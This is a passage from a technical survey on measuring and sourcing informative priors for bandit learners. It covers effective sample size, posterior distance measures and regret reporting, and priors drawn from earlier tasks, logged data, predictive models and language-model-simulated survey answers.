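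Learners usually don't know when a change has happened, so they often discount old observations, for example by multiplying their weight by 0.99 at each step. The total weight of past observations then never exceeds 100. If the prior counts as 10 observations and is not discounted, it always keeps at least $10/110$, or about 9%, of the weight. If the world changes faster and the learner uses a factor of 0.9, past data never count for more than 10 observations, and the prior keeps at least half the weight.

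The arms can also change. A news site that replaces its articles every day has no data on each new article, however many years of data it has on others. Data on earlier articles is useful mainly as a prior for the next ones. This prior helps with every new batch, so its total benefit to the site keeps growing. But if readers' tastes shift and the site does not update the prior, the error recurs with each batch, and the total harm grows in the same way.

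## How is a prior's influence measured across horizons?

A Beta(8,2) prior counts as 10 observations in the updating formula, however many rewards the learner has seen. As rewards accumulate, the prior's effect on the estimate shrinks, but the total regret it has prevented can keep rising. All three are reasonable measures of influence, so the claim that a prior fades is ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

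### Prior effective sample size

For beta and normal priors, the prior strength $n_0$ can simply be read off the updating formula. Most other priors have no such number. Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, supply one by comparing curvatures. The curvature of a distribution here is minus the second derivative of its log density, which is large where the distribution has a sharp peak. Their method has three steps:

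1. Take a very vague prior with the same mean as the real one.
2. Calculate the average curvature of its posterior after $m$ observations.
3. Find the $m$ at which this curvature equals that of the real prior, measuring both at the prior mean $\bar\theta$.

With one unknown quantity, the result is

$$m = \frac{i_p(\bar\theta)-i_0(\bar\theta)}{I(\bar\theta)},$$

where $i_p$ and $i_0$ are the curvatures of the real and the vague prior, and $I$ is the information in one observation. For Beta(8,2), the curvature at 0.8 is 35.9. The vague prior's is −26.6, because its density is U-shaped. Each observation adds 6.25, so closing the difference of 62.5 takes 10 observations, which matches the prior strength.

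Morita and colleagues suggest comparing this number with the size of the study. With 10 observations, a prior worth 1 observation is reasonable, while a prior worth 20 dominates the result. For experiments that adapt as results come in, they suggest calibrating the prior so that the data dominate early decisions. This makes sense in a clinical trial whose prior might be wrong, but in a cold start a good prior helps most with the early decisions.

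When a model has several unknown parameters, a single number for the prior's worth may not show how much that worth varies between them. Morita and colleagues give the example of a trial combining two cancer drugs, with 60 planned patients. Doctors knew each drug well but had no data on the combination. The prior was worth about 547 patients for the effects of the first drug alone, 757 for the second alone, and 0.01 for their interaction. For all the parameters together, it was worth 1.5 patients. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) makes a similar point about models of networks, where a prior's nominal count can differ from its actual worth because the parameters depend on one another.

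Effective sample size also doesn't reflect which arm the prior favours. In the earlier one-decision examples, Beta(8,2) on both arms was worth nothing, while Beta(8,2) on one arm and Beta(2,8) on the other was worth 0.3, although both pairs have a combined strength of 20.

### Different methods, different counts

For priors without a simple updating formula, methods that agree on beta and normal priors can give very different answers. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, compare several. One divides the variance of an observation by the variance of the prior. Their own method, ELIR, compares the prior's curvature with the information in an observation at every possible value, and averages the ratio over the prior:

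$$n_{\text{ELIR}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\frac{i_p(\theta)}{I(\theta)}\right].$$

The table shows their results for normal data with a variance of 100. The t-distributions have a scale of 1, so a normal prior of the same scale would count as 100 observations. The mixture gives equal weight to two normal distributions, each worth 25 observations by itself.

| Prior | Variance ratio | Morita and colleagues' method | ELIR |
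|---|---|---|---|
| t-distribution, 3 degrees of freedom | 33 | 133 | 67 |
| t-distribution, 10 degrees of freedom | 80 | 110 | 85 |
| t-distribution, 50 degrees of freedom | 96 | 102 | 96 |
| Mixture of two normals | 12.5 | 0 | 13.7 |

The method of Morita and colleagues uses the prior's shape only at its mean. It gives a high count for a t-distribution, which has a sharp peak there, and a count of zero for the mixture, which is flat there but clearly contains information. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) also warns that this method tends to give high counts for mixtures, while a method based on the prior's mean and variance tends to give very low ones. These problems affect hedged priors, which are usually heavy-tailed or mixtures.

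Neuenschwander and colleagues propose a test for choosing between the methods. If $N$ future observations come from the distribution that the prior predicts, the average effective sample size of the posterior should equal that of the prior plus $N$. They prove that ELIR passes this test for every $N$. In simulations with up to 1,000 observations, the other methods failed it, although their count for the prior seemed to converge to the ELIR value for large $N$.

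The choice of method matters in practice when trial designers use a prior in place of patients. One trial of secukinumab assigned 24 patients to the drug and only 6 to placebo, because the researchers had data from eight earlier placebo groups. If their prior had been a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, it would have counted as four times as many patients under one method as under another.

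### When the prior and the data disagree

None of these counts depends on the observed data. Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, therefore distinguish the information in a prior from its effect. A normal prior of strength 10 always contains 10 observations' worth of information, but unlike ten ordinary observations, it can move the estimate by any amount if its mean is far enough from the data.

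A more general approach compares two posteriors. *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* bases one on the real prior and $n$ observations, and the other on a vague prior and $n+m$ observations. The effective sample size is the $m$ that brings them closest together. Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Being an informed Bayesian*, use a version that can detect a harmful prior. They take the average squared distance between the true value and a random draw from the posterior, and find how many extra observations a learner with a baseline prior needs to reach the same average.

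For normal data with a flat baseline, the answer after $k$ observations can be written as

$$M(k) = \frac{2(n_0+k)^2}{2k+n_0(1+\Delta^2)}-k,$$

where $\Delta$ is the error of the prior mean in prior standard deviations. For a prior of strength 10, this gives:

| Observations, k | Prior mean exactly right | Off by 1 standard deviation | Off by 2 | Off by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7 | 10 | 1.4 | −5.8 |
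| 100 | 15.2 | 10 | −3.2 | −34.6 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 10 | −4.8 | −59.8 |

A correct prior is typically off by about one standard deviation, and with an error of that size its effective size equals its strength. A prior centred exactly on the truth has an effective size of 1.5 to 2 times its strength, which Reimherr and colleagues call "super-informative". Simulations that centre every prior on the true value therefore exaggerate how much a realistic prior helps.

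A negative number means that the learner would have done better without the prior, even with less data. As $k$ grows, $M(k)$ approaches $n_0(3-\Delta^2)/2$, so even the prior that is off by four standard deviations never does more harm than losing 65 observations would. This limit does not apply to bandits, because a bandit learner may never collect the data it needs to recover from a bad prior.

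Reimherr and colleagues average over many possible small samples. Jones and colleagues instead keep the analyst's data fixed. They imagine several researchers who start from the baseline prior and the same data, then each collect a different number of further observations. The effective size is the number collected by the researcher whose posterior is closest to the analyst's. Because the further observations are hypothetical, the method simulates them many times and averages the results.

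The resulting number can vary widely between datasets, and Jones and colleagues argue that it should, because a prior's real impact varies too. In *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability*, Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025) criticise most earlier methods for ignoring the data and so treating every prior as beneficial. They also point out that the few methods that allow for harmful priors need a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects the result. For example, Beta(8,2) has a strength of 10, but only 8 more than the uniform prior, which has a strength of 2.

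### The distance between two posteriors

Another approach is to give two learners the same data and different priors, and measure how far apart their posteriors are. The Wasserstein distance is convenient for this. If one pictures a distribution as a pile of sand, it is the average distance the sand must travel to form the other distribution. For a single quantity, it is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions:

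$$W = \int |F_1(\theta)-F_2(\theta)|\,d\theta.$$

Ley, Reinert and Swan (2015), in *Distances between nested densities and a measure of the impact*, derive limits on this distance for finite samples. For normal data, comparing a normal prior with a flat one, they can be written as

$$\frac{n_0}{n_0+n}\,|\bar x-\mu_0| \;\le\; W \;\le\; \frac{n_0}{n_0+n}\,|\bar x-\mu_0| + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\sigma n_0}{n\sqrt{n+n_0}}.$$

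The lower limit is how far the prior moves the estimate, which equals the prior's weight times the distance between the prior mean and the sample mean. The extra term in the upper limit covers the difference in width between the posteriors. It falls as $n^{-3/2}$, faster than the first term, which falls as $1/n$. The distance between the posteriors therefore falls as $1/n$ in general, and as $n^{-3/2}$ if the prior mean equals the sample mean.

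Exact formulas for the distance between the two posteriors exist only for a few simple models. In *The Wasserstein Impact Measure (WIM)*, Ghaderinezhad, Ley and Serrien (2020) estimate the distance by drawing random samples from both posteriors and comparing the samples. In a test on count data with a known exact answer, the median error was 0.08%. For success rates, the distance was always close to the lower limit.

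The measure has no sign, so a prior that moves the estimate 0.05 towards the truth gets the same score as one that moves it 0.05 away. It also needs a baseline. Ghaderinezhad and colleagues compare it with neutrality, which needs none. Neutrality is the posterior probability that the quantity lies below the value that best fits the data, and a value near one half is supposed to indicate that the prior has little influence. After 8 successes in 10 trials, however, neutrality is 0.46 with a Beta(8,2) prior and 0.62 with a uniform one. Beta(8,2) looks more neutral because it agrees with the data, even though it accounts for half the weight in the estimate.

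### One prior under several measures

Suppose the true success rate is 0.8 and exactly 80% of the observations so far are successes. With a Beta(8,2) prior, the posterior mean is always 0.8. With a uniform prior, it is $(0.8n+1)/(n+2)$, which is lower by

$$\frac{0.6}{n+2}.$$

Ley and colleagues show that the Wasserstein distance lies between $0.6/(n+2)$ and $2.2/(n+2)$. At $n=10$ the exact distance is 0.050, almost the same as the difference in means.

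| Measure | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior strength | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Difference between posterior means | 0.05 | 0.0059 | 0.0006 |
| The same difference, in posterior standard deviations | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Extra observations needed with the uniform prior | 16.2 | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| Reduction in expected squared error | 71% | 16% | 1.8% |

(The fourth row uses Reimherr and colleagues' criterion, and the last two rows average over the data that a true rate of 0.8 would produce.)

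The prior's influence appears constant in the first row but appears to fall by nearly 99% in the second. Over the same range, the total saving in log loss rises from 0.69 to 1.10 nats. The percentage shrinks even though the prior's head start, counted in extra observations, hardly changes, because each extra observation helps a learner much less when it already has a thousand.

### Small differences and close choices

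None of these measures shows whether the prior changes a decision. Suppose the learner can also choose a safe arm that always pays 0.7997. After 800 successes in 1,000 trials, the estimate for the risky arm is 0.8 with the Beta(8,2) prior and 0.7994 with the uniform one. A greedy learner would therefore choose the risky arm with the first prior and the safe arm with the second. If the safe arm paid 0.7, the learner would choose the risky arm with either prior, even though the posteriors would differ by the same amount.

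Each wrong choice loses little because the arms are nearly equal. If the true rate is 0.8, choosing the safe arm loses 0.0003 per decision, or 30 over 100,000 decisions. But as in the earlier safe-arm example, the greedy learner never finds out that its choice is wrong.

Thompson sampling responds more smoothly. It would choose the risky arm about half the time with either prior, with a difference of only about two percentage points. At the other extreme, Simchowitz and colleagues describe a rule that always chooses a particular arm if the prior gives that arm any probability of being the best, so an arbitrarily small change in the prior can change every decision. The distance between posteriors can therefore be a poor guide to regret unless the decision rule is also known.

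### The curve of V(T) and the crossover horizon

The most direct measure for a decision-maker is the value of the prior, $V(T)$, plotted over a range of horizons. The curve's height shows the total saving, and its slope the marginal saving. If the learners' rules do not depend on the horizon, one long run of each learner gives the whole curve, but rules tuned to $T$ need a separate run for every horizon. Atsidakou and colleagues, for example, set the error probability in BayesUCB to $1/T$ in their main bounds.

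If a prior is somewhat wrong, the curve may rise and then fall. The term "crossover horizon" may then refer to either the peak, where the prior stops helping with new decisions, or the point where the curve returns to zero because later losses have cancelled the early gains.

These points can be far apart. For example, a learner might report an estimate after each observation, using a normal prior of strength 10 whose mean is off by 0.7 noise standard deviations. Compared with using the sample mean, the prior improves only the first three estimates, but it keeps the total squared error lower until the 25th. A company that expects 20 observations per user should therefore keep this prior, although it makes 17 of the 20 estimates worse.

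With the smaller error of 0.5 from the earlier table, the curve peaks at 20 observations and never returns to zero. So a report that a prior "stops helping after 20 rounds" is ambiguous. It may justify reducing the prior's weight after round 20, but not starting without the prior.

### Catch-up rounds

A prior's influence on decisions can similarly be measured by how many extra rounds the uninformed learner needs to choose as well as the informed one. In the earlier two-armed problem with a 90% favourite and a gap of 0.2, the informed learner's first choice is wrong 10% of the time. The uninformed learner needs about 164 observations to reach that error rate. After the informed learner has seen 100 rewards, the uninformed learner needs about 118 more observations than that to match it. After 1,000 rewards, it needs about 104 more.

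This head start is easy to compare with the cost of collecting data, but it depends heavily on the problem. If the gap is 0.02 instead of 0.2, each of these numbers is about a hundred times as large at the corresponding stage of learning. If the prior removes all need to explore, as when the learner knows the best arm's mean, the head start can grow without limit.

The uninformed learner catches up only in the quality of its later choices. The extra regret from its early mistakes, about 5.8 in this example, stays in its cumulative total.

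### The percentage trap

Researchers often summarise a prior's benefit as a percentage reduction in regret at one horizon. Suppose a prior reduces regret by 50 units early on and has no effect afterwards. If the uninformed learner's regret is 200 at the end of a short experiment, the reduction is 25%. If its regret reaches 2,000 in a longer experiment, the same 50 units are a reduction of only 2.5%.

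Applying the shorter run's 25% to the longer run would give an expected regret reduction of 500, ten times the actual 50. A reader who saw only the 2.5% might reject a prior that reduces regret by 50, even though obtaining it means giving up only 5 units of reward. A percentage is still useful for comparing problems with different reward scales, provided that the two regrets appear beside it.

The percentage reduction in regret also depends on the decision rule. In Overman and Bayati's simulations with 2,000 arms, the same accurate prior reduced regret by 58% under Thompson sampling and by about 92% under a greedy rule.

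### What to report

The most useful results to publish are the absolute regret with and without the prior at several horizons, because readers can calculate every reduction in regret and every percentage from them. The horizons should include those that matter in practice and at least one that is much longer, since readers cannot tell from a single horizon whether the reduction is fixed or growing.

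Both learners should face the same problems, preferably the same individual draws. Suppose each learner's regret has a standard deviation of 50 across problems, and the two regrets have a correlation of 0.9. Comparing the learners on the same draws then takes a tenth as many runs as comparing them on separate draws to reach the same precision.

A study should fully describe its baseline, including the decision rule, any prior, and any initial trials. "No prior" can mean a uniform prior, a flat prior over an unlimited range, or a rule that first tries every arm once. These baselines can behave very differently over ten decisions.

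A sound comparison also includes deliberately wrong priors. In six-armed simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, one learner used the true prior and another wrongly assumed that the arms were independent and had prior means of zero. Because each task had only ten decisions, the experiment measures the early harm from the error but not how long it lasts. Varying the prior's error, its strength and its ranking of the arms separately would be even more informative, because each can do harm in a different way.

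Once real data arrive, the report can include a check for conflict with the prior. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for documenting priors, includes a check proposed by George Box in 1980 that measures how surprising the data would be if the prior were correct. Under Beta(8,2), a result at least as surprising as 4 successes in 10 trials has a probability of 4%. If the true rate is 0.4, the check gives a probability below 5% in about a third of cases after 5 trials, and in 63% after 10. The package reports a degree of conflict because such checks usually lack the power for a yes-or-no verdict. In a cold start, finding little conflict after a few observations is therefore weak evidence that the prior is right.

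## Where do useful priors come from, and how much have they saved?

Before real data arrive, designers have to judge a prior mainly by its source. Priors can come from earlier tasks, logs of past decisions, predictive models and language models. In tests on real people's choices, priors from language models have reduced regret by up to about 20%, and a few have increased it.

### Earlier tasks

A website that serves thousands of new users solves the same kind of problem repeatedly, with each user as a separate task. Data from earlier users show how much tastes vary, and learning a prior from those data is a form of meta-learning.

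For Bernoulli arms with beta priors, Simchowitz and colleagues pull one arm several times at the start of each task and count the successes. They estimate the prior mean from the average count and the prior strength from how much the counts vary between tasks. The latter takes at least two pulls per task. If the arm's success rate were exactly 0.8 in every task, two pulls would both succeed 64% of the time. If the rate comes from Beta(8,2), both succeed 65.5% of the time. With the much weaker Beta(0.8,0.2), both succeed 72% of the time, because an arm that succeeds once probably has a high rate.

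These differences are small, so the strength is harder to learn than the mean. With rates from Beta(8,2) and two pulls per task, the standard error of the estimated prior mean falls to 0.02 after about 220 tasks. The standard error of the estimated variance of the rates falls to a tenth of the variance after about 14,500 tasks. Correlations between arms also take many tasks to learn. For normal rewards, the number of tasks in Simchowitz and colleagues' guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of arms, or with the square if the variances and correlations are already known.

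In their six-armed simulations with ten decisions per task, the true prior means were 0.5 for one arm, 0.1 for another and 0 for the rest. Both learners that estimated the prior from earlier tasks soon earned more per task than the learner given a deliberately wrong prior. But the plotted results use whichever amount of exploration worked best at each point, which can't be known in advance in practice. The comparison showing a near match with a learner given the true prior also leaves out the reward lost during 5,000 exploratory tasks.

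That loss can be large. In this problem a random choice earns 0.1 on average, while always choosing the arm with the highest prior mean earns 0.5. Two random choices per task therefore lose about 0.8, or 4,000 over 5,000 tasks. If the learned prior then added 0.5 per task, the learner would need another 8,000 tasks to make up the loss.

*Meta-Thompson Sampling* (2021), by Kveton and colleagues, learns a prior across tasks without a separate exploration phase. The designer specifies a distribution over possible priors. At the start of each task, the learner draws one prior from this distribution and uses it for ordinary Thompson sampling, then updates the distribution from its observations. The method showed promise in synthetic experiments, although the regret analysis is conservative because it uses only one pull per task.

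A follow-up, *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (2021), accounts for the remaining uncertainty about the prior within each task instead of relying on a single sampled prior. In its experiments, the learner adapted quickly and was robust to a wrong initial distribution over priors. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning. One of its two algorithms widens the learned prior to protect against errors in it.

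Learning a prior is more worthwhile for many short tasks than for one long task. Suppose a learner makes 10,000 observations and reports an estimate after each one. Task means come from a normal distribution whose variance is a tenth of the noise variance, so the correct prior has strength 10. The learner is given this strength but not the prior mean, so it uses the average of all earlier tasks as the prior mean. In the first task it has no prior and uses the sample mean. The table gives total squared error in units of the noise variance.

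| Tasks | Observations per task | Saving if the prior were known from the start | Lost while learning the prior | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 29 | 5.6 | 24 |
| 100 | 100 | 283 | 7.7 | 276 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,260 | 9.2 | 2,251 |

A correct prior saves between 2.3 and 2.9 in every task, whether the task has 10 observations or 10,000. The total saving therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of tasks, while the total loss from having to learn the prior grows only logarithmically. After $m$ tasks, the remaining error in the prior mean adds about $0.93/m$ to the next task's loss, so even a prior learned from a single earlier task is worth using. A learner with one long task has no earlier tasks to learn from, and a correct prior would save it only 2.9. The prior can also be less accurate when tasks are short, because Simchowitz and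 colleagues' bound on the loss from a wrong prior grows with the square of the horizon.

### Logged data

A company can start a new learner from the log of a system it already runs. In the simplest version, each logged reward counts as one observation, so the log becomes a prior whose strength for each arm is the number of times the old system chose that arm.

Whether a log changes the growth rate of regret depends on its size. By Lai and Robbins's formula, with a gap of 0.5 and noise of 1, a learner has to pull an inferior arm about 55 times over a thousand decisions and 111 times over a million. Each logged pull of that arm replaces roughly one of these. A log with 40 of them therefore saves about 20 units of reward at either horizon, and regret still grows as $\log T$ afterwards. With 200 logged pulls, the learner would not need to pull the arm again until about 70 billion decisions. Formally,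 the rate changes only if the log grows at least as fast as $\log T$, but in practice a fixed log can be large enough to cover all the pulls a learner would need.

A guarantee that covers every possible gap requires far more data. With $N$ logged rewards from each of two arms, the learner can detect gaps larger than about $1/\sqrt N$ before it starts. Smaller gaps can still cause regret of up to about $T/\sqrt N$, which improves on the usual $\sqrt T$ rate only if $N$ grows faster than $T$. Over 10,000 decisions, reducing the worst-case regret from about 100 to about 10 would take a million logged rewards per arm.

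The composition of the log matters as much as its size. A good system rarely chooses inferior arms, so its log may contain 10,000 displays of the best advertisement and 10 of another. Those 10 replace only 10 of the 55 pulls that the new learner needs. A log also contains no rewards for options the old system did not choose. *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge* (Alamdari, Cao and Wilson, 2024) mentions that simulated data has an advantage here because it can include an answer for every option.

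Logs can also be biased, because the old system chose who saw what. Suppose half of a site's visitors are young and half are older. Advertisement A gets clicks from 10% of young visitors and 2% of older ones, and B gets clicks from 8% and 5%. B is slightly better overall, at 6.5% against 6%. But suppose the old system showed A to 90% of the young visitors and 10% of the older ones, and showed B to everyone else. Then A's click rate in the log is 9.2% and B's is 5.3%.

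A learner that estimates each group separately avoids this error, provided that the log records the groups. Another fix is to weight each logged reward by one over the probability that the old system would make that choice for that visitor. The weighted averages are correct on average but noisier, because they depend heavily on the few older visitors who saw A. If the log has 500 displays of A, the estimate for A is roughly as precise as one from 180 displays to random visitors. Neither method works if the old system never showed A to older visitors.

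Weighting also cannot correct for changes in taste since the old system collected its data. If an arm's mean may have shifted by up to $V$, even unlimited logged data leave its current value uncertain by up to $V$, so they can identify the better of two arms only if the arms differ by more than about $2V$. An upper-confidence learner can compute two upper limits for each arm, one from live data alone and one from all the data with an allowance for the shift, and use the lower one. How well this protects the learner depends on the allowance. In the earlier experiment with 500 logged rewards per arm, regret grew linearly when the allowance was much too small.

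A designer who cannot bound the shift between logged and live data can use the live data to choose how much weight to give the log, for example by training with several relative weights and keeping the one that best predicts live rewards. *Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces methods for limiting the harm from misleading early data to work by Chicheng Zhang and colleagues in 2019. It also describes a 2024 analysis by Changxiao Cai and colleagues, in which the similarity between the old and new problems determines whether transferred data reduce or increase regret.

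### Predictions for short-lived content

New content has no log of its own, but a model trained on older content can predict how well it will do. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing*, used such predictions at Glance, a company that shows content on phone lock screens. Its staff produced about 200 cards an hour, each linking to an article or video, and about 70% of the cards were obsolete within 48 hours, so the learner continually faced cold starts. Jia and colleagues define a "cold-start event" as a moment when none of the very good arms the learner has tried is still available.

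Glance already had a neural network that predicted the chance that a given user would engage with a given card, by clicking on it or viewing it for more than five seconds. For each new card, the researchers took the network's predictions for 500 random users and calculated their mean $\bar\mu$ and variance $\bar v$. They then chose the beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the card's prior. Its strength is

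$$n_0 = \frac{\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)}{\bar v}-1.$$

If the predictions average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the prior counts as 35 observations. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, it counts as 143. This is a questionable measure of confidence because $\bar v$ shows how much the predictions differ between users, not how accurate the network is. A card with nearly the same predicted appeal for everyone gets a strong prior even if the prediction is wrong.

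The learner then used Thompson sampling and updated each card's distribution every hour. It reserved about 20% of displays for cards with little data, or about 43 exploratory displays per card at the planned rates of 32,000 displays and 150 new cards an hour. After 43 displays, a prior of strength 35 would still have 45% of the weight, and one of strength 143 would have 77%. Most cards are shown for too short a time to get enough exploratory data to make the prior unimportant.

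The field experiment ran for 14 days in July 2021, with about 514,000 users and 18 million displays in the treatment group. Jia and colleagues compared the change in these users' engagement since May with the change among users who still had the company's ordinary recommender. The new method increased daily viewing time per user by 4.32%, or about 6 seconds, and clicks by 7.48%, or about 0.07.

Both groups benefited from the network's predictions, so these figures do not measure the value of the prior. They come closer to measuring what learning adds to a prior, because only the new method used feedback to correct a card's predicted appeal directly. The comparison does not isolate that effect, though, because only the ordinary recommender tailored its choices to each user.

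A separate offline test did compare warm and cold starts, using interaction data from May to July 2021. The researchers ran two versions of their method, one that removed weak cards in a single stage and one that used two stages. Both did substantially better with the network's priors than without them. The single-stage version with priors also clearly beat the two-stage version without them, so on this platform adding the priors helped more than adding a second stage.

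### Simulated answers from language models

Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so they may be able to predict preferences for which nobody has collected data. Alamdari and colleagues turned this idea into a warm start for bandits:

1. Invent a large number of users and describe each one in words, for example by age, income and political views.
2. Prompt a language model to answer as one of these users and choose between two options. If there are only a few options, ask about every pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.
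3. Treat the choices as rewards and train a bandit learner on them.
4. Let the learner continue with real users.

The learner was LinUCB, an upper-confidence rule for linear bandits. The researchers asked the model to compare options because its scores from 0 to 100 hardly differed between them. If the model reproduces users' behaviour, an option with success rate $p_i$ beats one with success rate $p_j$ with probability $\tfrac12(1+p_i-p_j)$. An option with a 10% success rate therefore beats one with 5% only 52.5% of the time, but enough comparisons will still put the options in the right order.

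In the first experiment, the learner chose among four styles of email asking for charitable donations. GPT-4o stood in for real donors, so the test measured how well other language models' answers matched GPT-4o's, not people's. Simulated answers from GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Small reduced regret by 14% to 17% over 1,000 decisions.

The second experiment used a survey of 1,970 Americans, who had each compared five pairs of hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines that differed in features such as efficacy and side effects. The learner tried to predict which vaccine each person would choose. With 10,000 simulated users, all four models reduced regret by 19% to 20% over the first 1,000 real choices. For GPT-3.5, the reduction was 19.2% after 1,000 choices, 14.9% after 2,000 and 8.1% after all 9,855.

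The total saving almost certainly kept rising even as the percentage saving fell from 19.2% to 8.1%. The number of decisions grew nearly tenfold, and the total would have shrunk only if the uninformed learner's regret had grown less than 2.4-fold. That is implausible because regret here counts failures to match a person's actual choice, and people's choices are only partly predictable. The next table shows the implied savings for two assumed error rates of the uninformed learner.

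| Real choices | Reduction in regret | Mistakes avoided if the error rate stays at 40% | Mistakes avoided if it drops to 30% after 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.2% | 77 | 77 |
| 2,000 | 14.9% | 119 | 104 |
| 9,855 | 8.1% | 318 | 247 |

Under both assumptions, the prior helped most at the start, but more than two-thirds of the total saving came after the first 1,000 choices. Under the first, mistakes avoided per thousand choices fell from 77 to 42 and then averaged 25.

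### When simulated answers do harm

Bayley and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original method, repeated the vaccine test and added two surveys of American adults. In one, 1,714 people each compared five pairs of hypothetical immigrants and chose which to admit. In the other, about 2,100 people each made ten choices among holiday destinations, and the researchers reduced these choices to comparisons between two destinations. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, averaging over ten runs.

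In the main results, the largest reduction in regret was 11.5%, for GPT-4o on the vaccine survey. The original study's larger figure of 20% covered only 1,000 choices. For GPT-3.5 with 10,000 simulated answers, the reduction was 9.5%, close to the original study's 8.1% over the whole survey.

Bayley and colleagues reversed a random share of the simulated answers to test how much error a warm start can tolerate. The table shows how much the warm start reduced regret for GPT-4o on the vaccine survey. A negative number means it increased regret.

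| Answers reversed | 1,000 simulated answers | 3,000 simulated answers | 10,000 simulated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 50% | −3.9% | −5.0% | −7.8% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −19.5% | −32.4% |

The warm start still helps after so many reversals because randomly reversing fewer than half of the model's answers weakens its preferences without changing their direction. If the model prefers one vaccine 70% of the time and the researchers reverse 30% of its answers, that vaccine still wins 58% of the comparisons. Reversing 50% of the answers turns every comparison into a coin flip, and with more reversals the preferences point the wrong way.

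Coin flips increased regret because LinUCB gives a simulated answer as much weight as a real one. The vaccine survey has about 9,850 real choices. If the simulated and real comparisons cover similar ground, 10,000 simulated answers still have about half the weight at the end of the survey, while 1,000 have about 9%. A learner that starts with 10,000 coin flips has a high-confidence estimate that the vaccines' features make no difference, and correcting it takes many real choices. The same weighting helps explain why good simulated answers still reduce regret late in the survey.

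Bayley and colleagues also tried replacing answers with random ones. The warm start never did worse than a cold start, even with 70% of the answers replaced, and they conclude that random errors are milder than reversals. But with two options, a random replacement matches the original answer half the time. Replacing 70% of the answers is therefore the same as reversing 35%, and at that level the warm start would still be expected to help on the vaccine survey. Replacing all of them would be the same as reversing 50%, which did harm. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that random errors are milder than reversals when both change the same share of answers.

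Some warm starts increased regret even without added errors. Across four models, three surveys and three amounts of simulated data, average regret was higher with the warm start in 7 of the 36 combinations. Only three of these increases were clear given the margins of error, all on the travel survey: Qwen with 1,000 and 3,000 answers, and Llama with 1,000. The increases were small, between 1.3% and 2.4%. One possible reason is the prompt, which began by telling the model that some states had recently weakened democratic principles. This may have made politics more important in the simulated choices than it was for real travellers.

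### An error measure that includes strength

Bayley and colleagues summarise the quality of a warm start in a single quantity, the prior error:

$$B_0 = \sqrt{(\theta_0-\theta^*)^\top A_0\,(\theta_0-\theta^*)}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the vector of feature weights learned from the simulated answers, $\theta^*$ is the vector of true weights, and the matrix $A_0$ records how much simulated data there is about each combination of features. An error adds more to $B_0$ where the learner has more simulated data, and so more confidence. With a single unknown, $B_0$ is the error of the prior mean times $\sqrt{n_0}$. The earlier condition for a prior that never makes an estimate worse on average, an error of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2/n_0}$, then becomes $B_0\le\sqrt2\,\sigma$. If the bias stays the same, ten times as many simulated answers make $B_0$ about 3.2 times as large.

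In their analysis, $B_0$ adds to the width that LinUCB needs to be reliably optimistic about every option. They conclude that a warm start beats a cold one if its $B_0$ is smaller than the cold learner's, which is the length of $\theta^*$. This compares two upper bounds on regret, so it does not prove that the warm start's regret is lower. They did not estimate the cold learner's $B_0$, so the condition remains untested on the surveys.

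As a way of ranking models, however, the measure worked well. The table shows estimated prior errors and regret reductions with 10,000 unaltered answers.

| Model | Vaccines: prior error | Reduction | Immigration: prior error | Reduction | Travel: prior error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.4 | 11.5% | 56.2 | 0.5% | 26.9 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 | 10.6% | 59.2 | −1.4% | 28.2 | 0.8% |
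| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.0 | 9.5% | 57.1 | 0.0% | 28.1 | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 62.3 | 7.1% | 56.9 | 0.2% | 28.9 | −2.5% |

Within each survey, models with smaller prior error reduce regret more. In any one survey, the rankings of four models by error and by reduction would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. But on the immigration survey, all four reductions are within the margin of error of zero, so their order may be partly luck. Prior error also cannot be used to compare surveys, since the errors are smallest for travel but the reductions are largest for vaccines.

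A bigger practical limitation is that estimating $B_0$ requires the real answers, which a designer facing a cold start does not have. Bayley and colleagues suggest developing a lighter check that could reject a bad prior before it is used. A small pilot survey might do this, but differences as small as those between the models on the immigration survey would be hard to detect.

A later version of a model can also produce a worse prior. With 1,000 simulated answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo in early 2025, regret fell by 17.6% on the vaccine survey and 13.0% on the immigration survey. With answers from the same product about nine months later, it fell by 7.2% and 0.9%. (For 10,000 answers on the vaccine survey, the published figures for the two periods are identical, including the margins of error, so they probably come from the same runs.) All the models in these experiments are old by late 2026,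 and newer ones may imitate survey respondents better.

### Newer designs

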